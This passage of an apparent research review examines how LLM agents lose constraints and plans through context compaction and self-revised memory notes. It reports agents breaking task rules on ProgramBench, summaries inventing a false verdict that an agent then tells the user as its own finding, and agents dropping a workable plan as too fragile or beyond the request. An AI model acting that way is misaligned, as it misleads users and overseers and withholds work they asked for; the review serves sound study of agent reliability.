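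Zahn and Chana's constraints instead disappeared faster after the first round. Their summaries shrank as the rounds went on, with total compression rising from 9 to 17 to 31 times, so we can't separate the effect of repeated rewriting from the effect of less space. At 31 times, the original 23,000 characters become about 740, which leaves an average of at most 37 characters for each of the 20 constraints. A fair test would compare the third summary with a single summary of the same length written from the full conversation. The study of agents handing notes to one another had a similar control, and most of the loss there came from writing each note from the previous one.

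Zahn and Chana report two very different results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a reason not to rely on their exact percentages. When they compressed a list of drug facts by a factor of 36.7, the model could still answer 40 percent of questions about it. In their comparison of several models, it answered none after compression by a factor of only 5. They don't explain the difference.

How quickly repeated summaries lose constraints affects when a scaffold should compact. At 50,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 59 percent of early constraints, compared with 36 percent at 100,000. But an agent that compacts at 50,000 tokens needs about twice as many summaries. If the second summary also kept 59 percent, 35 percent would survive both, and compacting early would gain nothing. If it kept 93 percent, as later rounds on ProgramBench did on average, 55 percent would survive. Wang and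 colleagues measured only single compactions, so their data can't show which case is more realistic.

### Why the work often continues normally

Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. Each model's finished work was about equally good at every threshold on ProgramBench and on PaperBench, where an agent reproduces the results of a machine learning paper. GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Results on a third test, training small language models, varied too much to interpret.

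GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, was more sensitive to compaction. Its PaperBench score was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. Across all the tests, its results began to decline at about eight compactions per run, but its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same at every threshold. The study used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed a small decline in the other models.

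Agents can recover most of what they need from their files, which probably explains the stable scores. *Delivery, Not Storage* likewise describes a single compaction as nearly lossless for continuing a task, but shows that recovery takes extra tokens. In nine recorded sessions, agents reread material 61 times. In 24 of those cases, they had first read it before a compaction. The worst run used about 31,600 tokens on rereading.

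Recovery doesn't always work, even when all the information is still available. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up anything again. They limited MiniMax-M3 to contexts of 16,000 tokens or fewer, at most a tenth of the lowest threshold in the other study. As the limit shrank, success rates fell, and the agent more often solved a task in only one of two runs. Performance dropped more on longer tasks.

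Min and colleagues also restarted the agent from the same point with its recent history either intact or summarized. On the first step, the agent with the summarized history made 0.108 more blocked or failed actions on average, or about one extra for every nine compactions. Since everything else was the same, the summary must have caused the difference. The agent seems to have lost track of where it was in the task.

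*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a theoretical treatment of agent memory, predicts that when lost details can't be recovered, errors in the finished work grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. A mistake in one summary affects what the agent looks up next, and so carries into the following summary. When the agent can retrieve lost details, the paper predicts that errors stay level, which is roughly what happened with the two models that had larger context windows. ProgramBench and PaperBench therefore don't test the more worrying case, where details are lost for good.

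### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

Scores can also stay stable while agents break rules. Salle and colleagues rescored their runs, giving zero to any in which the agent had broken a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run had. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule, and each group had few violations.

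Timing helps separate these explanations. In the main text, Salle and colleagues write that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it starts. Their detailed counts support this for only one model. Claude Opus 4.6 first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, usually within about 30 steps. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11 violating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Cheating could also cause rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in its summary.

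Most violations by the two OpenAI models came after a summary that had dropped the rule in question, but their summaries dropped most rules, so this alone is weak evidence that dropping a rule leads to violations. A better comparison treats each rule after each compaction as a separate case and leaves out runs in which the agent had already cheated before the first compaction. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where it was missing from the summary (0.6 percent) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where it was still there (0.3 percent). In the real coding sessions, they violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 percent) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19 percent). Both differences are in the expected direction, but both could easily be due to chance.

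The contrast was much larger in the inbox experiment (37 percent against 8 percent), where the lost instruction applied to what the agent was doing at that moment. A ban on using the internet matters only when the agent would otherwise go online, and about half of the constraints that summaries dropped in the coding sessions never came up again. The danger of losing a rule therefore depends on how often the agent would break it without being told about it.

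### Rules that fade without any rewriting

An instruction can also lose its influence while it is still in the context, as in the self-play debates. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this fading from compaction, which deletes the instruction altogether, though a long job can involve both.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured fading in conversations where no text was summarized or removed. Twelve models investigated a simulated software failure and received eight formatting rules in the second turn. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, which a program checked against the rules.

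Without extra material in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5 and 20 percent at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's rate fell from 60 to 10 percent. Both models included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 followed every rule at every length, so compliance does not always decline as the history grows. Even with the extra material, the histories reached only about 35,000 tokens, far below the usual thresholds for compaction.

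The title overstates these results. Gamage tracked individual rules in only four models, and compliance with most prohibitions barely fell in any of them. Most of the effect comes from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral Large 3, a ban on code blocks, where compliance fell from 100 to 53 percent. All the rules concern formatting, and Gamage did not test whether bans on harmful actions weaken in the same way.

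Gamage favors the explanation that the growing history competes with the rule for the model's attention. But each reply that includes an incident number also gives the model an example to follow in the next one, while a reply without bullet points doesn't obviously remind it of the ban. Once the model uses a bullet point, that becomes an example too. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate these influences.

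CONPACT allows a rough comparison between fading and rewriting, because Wang and colleagues also tested models that still had the full history. They asked how often a model obeyed a constraint when nobody had stated it, when it was somewhere in the full history, when the history had gone through compaction, and when the researchers restated it after the summary. These are the results for the tool-use records:

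| Model and test | Never stated | Full history | Summary | Restated after summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, multiple choice | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, multiple choice | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free replies and tool calls | 27.8% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 99.7% |

In the multiple-choice test, gpt-oss-120b obeyed the rule about 40 percentage points less often with the summary than when the researchers restated the rule. With the full history, it already obeyed about 33 points less often than with the restated rule. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 largely ignored the rule in the full history and obeyed it more often with the summary. Compaction may help such models by bringing a surviving rule closer to the question, though the shorter text alone could also have changed their answers.

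The results differ in the last row, where gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools. It obeyed the constraint in 73 percent of cases with the full history but in only 32 percent with the summary, nearly as low as when nobody had stated the constraint. This test used only six of the constraints and left out replies that the judge couldn't classify, but it is closer to an agent's work. In it, rewriting the history reduced compliance more than the history's length did. The histories also nearly filled these models' context windows, so constraints may fade less in a model that can read a million tokens.

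## Notes of learned lessons that get worse with rewriting

A bad compaction summary affects one job, but a bad note on disk can affect every later job that loads it. Many agents keep notes on disk to learn from experience, because this lets developers improve an agent without retraining its model. The notes often help at first, but in several recent experiments they became less useful as the model kept revising them. Sometimes the agent eventually did worse than it had without notes.

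### From experience to advice

After each task, or each small batch of tasks, the model reads a record of what the agent did and revises a list of general lessons. The scaffold then puts the list into the prompt for later tasks. If Nₖ stands for the current notes and Eₖ for the record of the latest work, then

Nₖ₊₁ = LLM(prompt, Nₖ, Eₖ).

This has the same form as the rule for compaction, but a lesson has to be right about tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. Summaries mostly fail by leaving something out, as with the lost side constraints. Lessons can also fail by claiming too much, as when advice that holds for one kind of task becomes advice for all tasks. The assigned goal is safer here than in compaction because each new task comes with its own instructions.

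### Nineteen solved puzzles

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this loop on puzzles modeled on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles came from six families, with rules such as "change only the largest object" or "keep only the objects inside the frame", so the researchers knew which lessons applied to which puzzles.

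They picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then went through the same puzzles one at a time and updated its notes after each, with the correct solution in front of it. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19, or 53 percent. When it instead wrote its notes from all 19 puzzles in a single update, it still solved 18 or 19. The prompts and solutions were the same in both cases, which points to the repeated updating as the cause. (The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the share of failures, but in the body it is the share of successes.)

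Ten repetitions gave a less dramatic result. Notes from a single update led to an average of 70.0 percent, while notes from step-by-step updates led to an average of 55.8 percent. The 14-point gap is large compared with the variation between runs, but neither method stayed near 100 percent.

The original 100 percent was probably too high a baseline. In ten runs without notes, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent on a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which it solved at least half the time. Even if the 19 puzzles were the easiest of these, they can't have averaged more than about 65 percent. The researchers seem to have selected puzzles that the model happened to solve once, and it would have failed some of them on a second try anyway. Compared with this lower baseline, the single update did no visible harm, and the step-by-step updates lowered the score by perhaps ten points instead of 47.

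The larger set gives better evidence of damage. After one pass through the puzzles, the average was 55.1 percent, barely changed, but 11 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. Chance can't explain this, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time fails ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The other 22 puzzles must have averaged about 83 percent, so the notes made some puzzles easier and others almost impossible. After ten passes, 13 puzzles went unsolved and the average across all 33 was 38.5 percent. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) likewise reports that revisions break some answers while repairing others.

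### A rise and then a fall

Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own notes in OpenCode, where the models could inspect, revise and delete any note. The table gives the percentage of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | Without notes | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
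| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

Each model's best score is the highest of several measurements, so it is partly a matter of luck, and some decline would follow even if the notes had stopped getting better or worse. GPT-5.5's best score is only one puzzle above its score without notes, but luck is a poor explanation for the declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each lost 11 puzzles out of 50. Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its original level, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell to its original level or below.

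The length of the prompt doesn't explain the decline either. When the researchers padded it with unsolved puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 fell by less than four points. Rewording the prompt recovered part of the loss in GPT-5.4, raising its score from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. The most effective wording was an instruction to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint".

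### What in the update does the damage

To find the cause, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could see or do when it updated its notes, which it did after every puzzle. After 400 steps, they tested it on 50 new puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its old notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
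| Add and delete notes, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No notes, but raw records of solved puzzles | 76.6% |
| No notes and no records | 38.6% |

The table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting in place is the most damaging step. Forbidding it while leaving everything else the same gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs with rewriting. Hiding the old notes gained another 20 points. The model's earlier lessons seem to have misled it when it wrote new ones, even if it couldn't change them. Hiding the old notes no longer helped when each update covered eight puzzles, which meant far fewer updates.

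Allowing the agent to delete lessons raised its score from 50 to 64 percent, and from 56 to 66 percent with eight puzzles per update. Forgetting a lesson can therefore make an agent more capable if the lesson is a false rule about puzzles, even though forgetting an instruction such as "do not delete anything until I confirm" makes it more dangerous.

The raw records did best, partly because of their format. The records that led to 76.6 percent contained working code. Records in ordinary language led to 70.4 percent, almost the same as notes the model wrote without seeing earlier ones. Writing up an experience once may therefore reduce performance very little.

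Results from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents move objects with text commands, support this. GPT-5.4-mini completed 52 percent of tasks without notes and 91 percent with records of earlier runs. With three published systems for writing lessons, it completed between 57 and 75 percent. The "raw" records were summaries of individual runs that no model later merged or revised. On AppWorld the comparison was closer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with written lessons, at 74 percent against at most 70 percent with records.

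### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues knew the true puzzle families, so they could see where the notes went wrong. One problem was grouping unlike cases. When GPT-5.4 had to update its notes after every puzzle, it added a step to a lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame. The new step was to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and, if there was one, mark the center of its partner inside. This combined parts of two other families, and no puzzle in the set required it.

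Rewriting also dropped the conditions under which a lesson holds. In the household simulation, GPT-5-nano rewrote a good set of notes 200 times. An early version recommended the desk lamp for tasks that involve examining an object under a light, one of the six task types. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes contained the advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp". An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with no notes. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found more generally that broad lessons do more harm outside their original setting than specific ones.

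The third problem, overfitting, is the reverse. When all the puzzles came from one family, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its notes described the examples instead of the rule behind them. A household note was also too specific. Its instruction was to put a heated mug directly into the cabinet, although other tasks of this type call for a countertop or a shelf. That note came from a mixed set of tasks, so notes can be too specific even when the examples are varied.

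### Sudden collapse and slow overload

Notes can also get much worse in a single rewrite, which *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls context collapse. The paper describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each AppWorld task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. After the next rewrite, the notes were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved without notes.

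This was a single case, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues later saw something similar in the household simulation. GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes into a "single, repeatable loop" for every kind of task, cutting the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960. Qwen3.5-27B then completed 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37. By the next update, the list had begun to grow again, to two notes and 3,410 characters.

*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a remedy called ACE, which stores lessons as separate entries. The model proposes new entries, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can wipe out everything. This prevents collapse, but performance can still decline. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports on an ACE agent that labeled financial data and could only add entries. Its accuracy peaked at 57 percent after 150 steps and fell to 7 percent after 1,000, by which time it had 919 entries. In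 72 percent of a sample of late failures, the agent gave no usable answer. The quantity of advice may have overwhelmed the agent more than any one entry misled it. That would differ from the result with padded prompts, where GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 coped well with far more text, though the padding contained no instructions to follow.

### Rules that produce their own evidence

More experience may not correct an agent's wrong notes, because that experience depends on the notes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The agent acts on a faulty rule, the task record includes those actions, and the model then infers the same rule from the record. Deleting the rule doesn't stop the loop, because the records remain.

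One experiment compared agents that stored the advice they had written with agents that threw it away after each task and wrote new advice from the records. The agents that stored their advice did worse in all four comparisons. The largest difference was 28 points, for Llama 4 Scout in the household simulation, and the smallest was 3.3 points, for Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same simulation. This shows that keeping the advice did harm, but the harm could have come from reusing the same bad advice, even if the agents never copied it into new advice.

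To see whether harmful notes lead to more harmful notes, Wang and colleagues flagged a note as harmful if the success rate of tasks that used it was at least five percentage points lower than that of tasks that didn't. Notes derived from work done under a flagged note were flagged more often in most of six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this is only an association. Notes that an agent looks up for hard tasks would seem harmful even if they were correct, and so would later notes about the same tasks.

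Qwen3-Coder-Next also received ready-made rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. It succeeded on 23 percent without rules, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with incorrect ones. With incorrect rules it completed about one fewer task than with no rules, so a faulty note doesn't always do much immediate damage.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of how a bad rule survives. An ACE agent working on AppWorld wrote a rule that it should always give a non-empty answer when it finished a task, although many tasks ask for an action and expect no answer. With this and similar rules in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69 percent of such tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without them. Yet when the model reviewed its lessons, it marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It could check that the agent had followed the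 rule, but it had no run of the same task without the rule for comparison.

Agents can also strengthen wrong memories by grading their own work too favorably. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory's influence as the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the trust the agent places in it. As an invented example, suppose an agent gives a memory a trust weight of 0.2 if it has a poor grade and 0.8 if it has a good one. If the agent wrongly gives its own mistake a good grade, the mistake has four times the influence it would have had with a poor grade, even if grades don't affect retrieval. Self-graded memories can still be useful on balance. On a test of database queries, an agent with such memories answered 54.0 percent correctly, compared with 52.4 percent for the same agent without memory.

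### Whether the notes converge

Some of these notes do seem to converge on advice so general that it would fit any task. In a household experiment with ExpeL, another system for writing lessons, the top-ranked note began as a specific tip about examining one object with the help of another. After 200 updates it read "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", followed by more advice of the same kind. The example closest to an attractor in the wording itself comes from work by Gao and colleagues (2025), cited in *Agentic Context Engineering*, in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt for testing software kept producing nearly identical instructions, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

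Other notes became more specific or settled on different rules. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, one set of notes had shrunk to a single strategy of finding the frame, erasing everything outside it and hollowing out the objects inside. In another run, only two notes remained after 250 puzzles from the same six families, both about grouping objects by shape. These runs used different puzzles, so the final notes could reflect the puzzles as well as the model.

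Pham and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only their order and the random choices in the model's sampling. In one AppWorld setting, three sets of notes led to success rates of 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 percent, against 78.4 percent without notes. Notes with such different effects can't have reached the same state. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites Ye and colleagues (2026) for similar order effects in two other methods. But in another of Pham and colleagues' AppWorld settings, all three sets did harm, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, the same 11 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. Both results suggest that notes can go wrong in the same way repeatedly.

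Although different success rates can show that two sets of notes differ, equal rates don't show that they match, because an agent can fail equally often for different reasons. Asadolahi and colleagues call the level of error toward which a self-graded memory moves a "corrupted attractor", but two memories could reach that level with entirely different mistakes. To find an attractor in the content, researchers would have to run Perez and colleagues' test on notes, giving every chain the same records.

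A falling score also doesn't show that an agent is returning to its trained default. The score without notes measures that default, at least on these puzzles. GLM 5.2 ended with exactly its no-notes score, which could mean that its notes had become useless or that their good and bad effects canceled out. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below theirs, so their notes must have been pulling them away from their defaults. On one puzzle, which required erasing every object of a certain color, GPT-5.4 would have done better to fall back on its default. It got all ten test grids right without notes, but with the note about frames, it looked for a frame, erased everything outside it and got all ten wrong.

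## One coding session replayed with different summaries

Woolford and Suzuki examined what happened to one decision in a coding session, which test scores rarely show even when they reveal that an agent has become less capable. The agent chose a way to solve its task, but after its first compaction it built something else and told the user that the approach it had chosen was impossible. The researchers restarted the session more than 250 times from just before that compaction, mainly to see how the compaction method affected what the agent did next.

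### The plan and the workaround

The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics card, and worked in Pi, a program that runs in a terminal. Claude Sonnet played the user, who complained about copying text from Pi. When the user selected part of a reply with the mouse and pasted it elsewhere, the text had line breaks where the terminal had wrapped long lines, along with stray spaces and indentation. The user asked the agent to find out why, get one case working with a normal Pi extension (an add-on), and report what an extension couldn't do.

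The agent spent the first 333 entries of the session investigating. It found that Pi passes extensions the object that runs its terminal display, which contains the function for copying selected text. An extension could therefore hook that function, inserting its own code to clean the text whenever the user copies something. In its reasoning, the agent wrote "decision: capture the TUI via an invisible widget and wrap the instance method" (TUI means the terminal interface). The compaction came before the agent had written any of the extension.

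Afterward, the agent built a workaround and reported that "The mouse-selection copy has no hook". When the user objected, it found the hook again. Pi's code was still on disk, so the agent could have checked it at any time. Enough of the user's request had survived for the agent to keep working on it, but the agent had lost its plan for meeting the request. The case shows how a decision can disappear while the assigned goal stays roughly in place.

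### Restarting from the same moment

Woolford and Suzuki saved the conversation, the project files and the rest of the agent's working environment as they were just before the compaction. The history had already passed Pi's threshold, so each new run began by compacting it. The researchers compared three methods:

| Method | What the agent has afterward | What it can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim record (transparent-compact-pi) | Every user message and all of the agent's visible text, word for word and in order, with a short line for each tool call | The full history, including earlier reasoning |
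| Digest (pi-vcc) | The start of the user's first request, lists of files, a few commands, and the most recent stretch in shortened form | Earlier entries, but not reasoning |
| Summary (Pi's default) | A new text that the model writes under fixed headings | Nothing |

Only the last method uses a model to write the replacement. All three remove the agent's reasoning from its context, and the agent had stated its decision only in that reasoning.

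The researchers registered their measure before collecting any results. A run counted as keeping the plan if the code it had committed by the end of the first turn, or after 90 minutes, hooked Pi's own mouse copy. Any other outcome counted as not keeping it, even a sensible alternative such as a separate command for copying clean text. Three instances of Claude Opus scored each run from its code and final message, after the researchers removed words that could reveal the method. The three agreed on every run, and GPT-6.1 Sol later reproduced all of their scores, so the results don't depend on one model's reading of the code.

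These precautions matter because Woolford wrote the verbatim method himself, but they can't correct for the choice of case. The researchers picked this session because compaction had derailed it, and their pilot runs had already favored the verbatim method, with at least 70 percent of runs keeping the plan compared with about 40 percent for the other two. The experiment compares the methods on only one session and one task, so it can't be used to estimate how often compaction derails an agent. The researchers have so far found only a handful of similar cases, all less clear.

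It also provides little evidence about long chains of summaries, because the runs restarted from the session's first compaction and the typical run went through only two before it ended.

### How often the agent kept its plan

| Model | What the agent had | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full history, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Verbatim record | 24 of 35 (69%) |
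| Qwen3.8-27B | Verbatim record without guidance | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Verbatim record without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Digest | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Summary | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Verbatim record without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Summary | 0 of 20 |

With its full history and no compaction, the agent carried out its decision in every run. Because it didn't often change its mind anyway, lost plans in the other runs are evidence about the effect of compaction. The runs without compaction needed a context window of about 524,000 tokens, which the researchers could fit on their hardware only by storing the model at lower precision. This setup doesn't explain the perfect score, because when they checked the verbatim method in it, only seven of ten runs kept the plan.

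The verbatim record did better than the digest (p = 0.003) and the summary (p = 0.005), although nearly a third of its runs still lost the plan. To find out why it did better, Woolford and Suzuki ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

The first removed the guidance, which tells the agent what is missing from its context, how to recover it, and that the remaining statements are earlier claims, not checked facts. The number of runs that kept the plan fell from 24 to 20 out of 35. This result is inconclusive (p = 0.18) because an experiment of this size could have detected only a large drop.

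The second ablation left the guidance mostly intact but prevented the agent from recovering its earlier reasoning. The agent kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the digest and the summary combined (p = 0.006). The advantage of the verbatim record therefore doesn't depend on access to the passage where the agent announced its decision. That access may still help, since the full version had a higher rate, but the researchers did not test the two versions against each other.

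Neither ablation isolates the effect of preserving the agent's words, because both versions kept a lookup tool that the summary runs lacked. As a rough check, we can count only the runs that never used the tool. Across the three verbatim versions, 31 of these 65 runs (48 percent) kept the plan, compared with 37 percent of the summary runs. This gap is much smaller than the one between 69 and 37 percent, but it probably understates how much the record contributes, because agents that skip the tool may also be less careful in other ways.

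The contrast was much larger on GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted OpenAI model. Terra continued the session that Qwen had begun, so it read another model's history in both conditions. The researchers left out the digest because, in five of ten pilot runs with it, the model stopped to ask the user to finish the message. The digest had cut off the user's request without marking the cut.

### Doubts the agent had already settled

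To see how agents lost the plan, Woolford and Suzuki read the Qwen runs in full, including the reasoning, with help from AI tools. They did this after scoring, so the patterns they found are possible explanations that still need separate testing.

Before the compaction, the agent had doubted whether an extension could reach the copy function, then worked out that it could. None of the three methods kept this answer in the agent's context. The same doubt could easily arise again, though, because anyone reading Pi's code would notice that it offers no official way to change how copying works.

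Even among the 15 agents with the full, uncompacted history, six worried that the hook would be difficult, fragile or too unusual for a normal extension. All six decided in favor of it, most of them within an entry or two. After compaction, agents had to decide again with less information. Of the 101 Qwen runs that lost the plan, 65 lost it because the agent came to believe that hooking the copy function was impossible. In another 24, the agent thought the hook would be too fragile or would go beyond what the user had asked for. Most of the other 12 ran out of time.

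The agents' second answers leaned toward caution. These runs can't show whether caution is the model's trained default, because they all began from the same bold decision. A comparison would need a session where the agent first decided against a hook, to see whether compaction ever makes it bolder.

Missing facts don't fully explain the change either. Five agents that lost the plan after a summary rediscovered that extensions receive the display object but still said there was no hook. Agents also drew opposite conclusions from the same lines of Pi's code. One took the copy function to be "fixed at construction" and gave up on it, while another saw a property that an extension could overwrite.

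What the agents expected to find seems to have affected whether they kept the plan. Across the five versions with compaction, 76 agents mentioned the hook before rereading the relevant file, and 65 of them (86 percent) kept the plan. Of the 86 that reread the file without mentioning the hook first, 38 (44 percent) kept the plan. Bayesian learners with different priors would behave similarly. But this is only a correlation, since an agent that already favored the hook would be more likely both to mention it and to build it.

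In a few runs, the agent's view of the task changed instead. One agent with the verbatim record found the hook again and called it "the real fix", but built a menu for picking lines of text and left the hook for later. An agent with a summary also found the hook again but rejected it as not a "normal pi extension". Before the compaction, the agent had read the same request and seen no conflict with the hook. This rejection is the closest the case comes to a change in the goal, because the agent began to treat part of the user's unchanged wording as a stricter limit.

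### Two carriers of a decision

Woolford and Suzuki propose that a decision can survive a compaction through its explicit statement, here the passage in the agent's reasoning, or through the traces it leaves in later words and actions. When the agent first thought of the hook, it also wrote in its visible text that it would check how extensions are "wired to the TUI instance", and its next searches looked into this. The verbatim record preserved that sentence and a line for each search, and a reader could work out the plan from them.

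The explicit statement worked when agents recovered it in time. With the full verbatim method, agents used the lookup tool 37 times. Eight of these lookups were about the design or earlier decisions, and six returned the original plan. Five agents adopted the plan immediately and kept it. The sixth looked it up only after rereading Pi's code and settling on another approach, and it then told the user that the built-in copy couldn't be replaced.

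Agents without the guidance also made 37 lookups, but none were about the design. They were for old commands, test output or earlier findings about the code. The guidance evidently affected what agents looked for, though its effect on the final result is uncertain.

The best evidence for the second carrier comes from the version without access to earlier reasoning. In 28 of its 70 runs, the agent quoted or paraphrased the sentence about how extensions are wired. It kept the plan in 21 of those runs (75 percent) and in 19 of the other 42 (45 percent). The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too, but no agent in this version could have recovered the original statement of the decision.

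The digest and the summary led to similar overall results, but agents failed at different points. With the digest, 23 of 35 agents saw the hook as a workable idea, but only 12 of them followed through. The digest showed that the agent had read the file with the copy function, but not what it had concluded from it. With the summary, many agents never considered the hook a real option. Only 18 did, and 13 of them followed through.

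An assigned goal may leave similar traces. If an agent has compared the prices of lentils and chicken across weeks of menus, the record suggests that low cost is a goal, even if nobody repeats the instruction. A prohibition is harder to reconstruct because obeying it leaves little evidence in the record.

### When a summary's claim becomes the agent's own finding

Qwen wrote something negative about hooking or reaching Pi's copy function in all 35 of its summaries, and in 26 it stated flatly that this was impossible, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Pi doesn't show earlier reasoning to the summarizer, so Qwen saw a long investigation but no result, and apparently made one up.

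Of the 35 agents, 31 showed they knew they were relying on a second-hand account, either by mentioning the compaction or by referring to the summary or their earlier work as something reported to them. Twelve checked a specific claim, almost always one about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle. The agents were rarely as suspicious of the verdict on the hook. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the copy, although it had not confirmed this. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, in which someone remembers a claim but is wrong about where it came from.

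The Qwen runs don't clearly show that the false claims caused the lost plans. The summary's verdict had no clear link to whether an agent kept the plan, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen entries. On Terra, all 20 summaries presented the session as a finished investigation, and 16 concluded that there was no supported hook. All of those runs lost the plan, so they can't show whether the more strongly worded summaries did more harm.

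Agents often act on what a summarizer has added. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt while working on AppWorld tasks. A separate model checked whether each entry had a basis in a tool result or the previous summary. Up to 68 percent of the open to-do items had none, compared with 3 percent of exact identifiers such as names and numbers. Min and Chen then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent had carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported only four of these entries and contradicted three.

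In one of these tasks, the user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original request was still in the agent's context, word for word, but the agent followed the summary instead.

The figure of 29 in 35 would be more informative with a comparison from successful runs, where agents presumably follow their to-do lists too. A to-do item can also be sensible without having come from a tool result. But deleting the unsupported entries before the agent read them raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across four settings, which suggests that at least some were harmful. Each summary contained roughly four unsupported plans and decisions, but only about a fifth of these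 reappeared in the next summary. Min and Chen conclude that the model writes new ones each time, so a consistent slant in its guesses could enter the agent's memory at every compaction.

Other studies describe how a tentative result can become a firm one. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which commands timed out and Claude Code's summaries recorded their partial output as confirmed results. Later sessions accepted those results without checking. According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), commercial memory products turn hedged remarks into confident facts, and agents are then influenced more by how confident a statement sounds than by where it came from. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent can't correct a wrong conclusion once the material behind it is gone. In the copying task, that material was still on disk, but many agents reread it without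 correcting the mistake.

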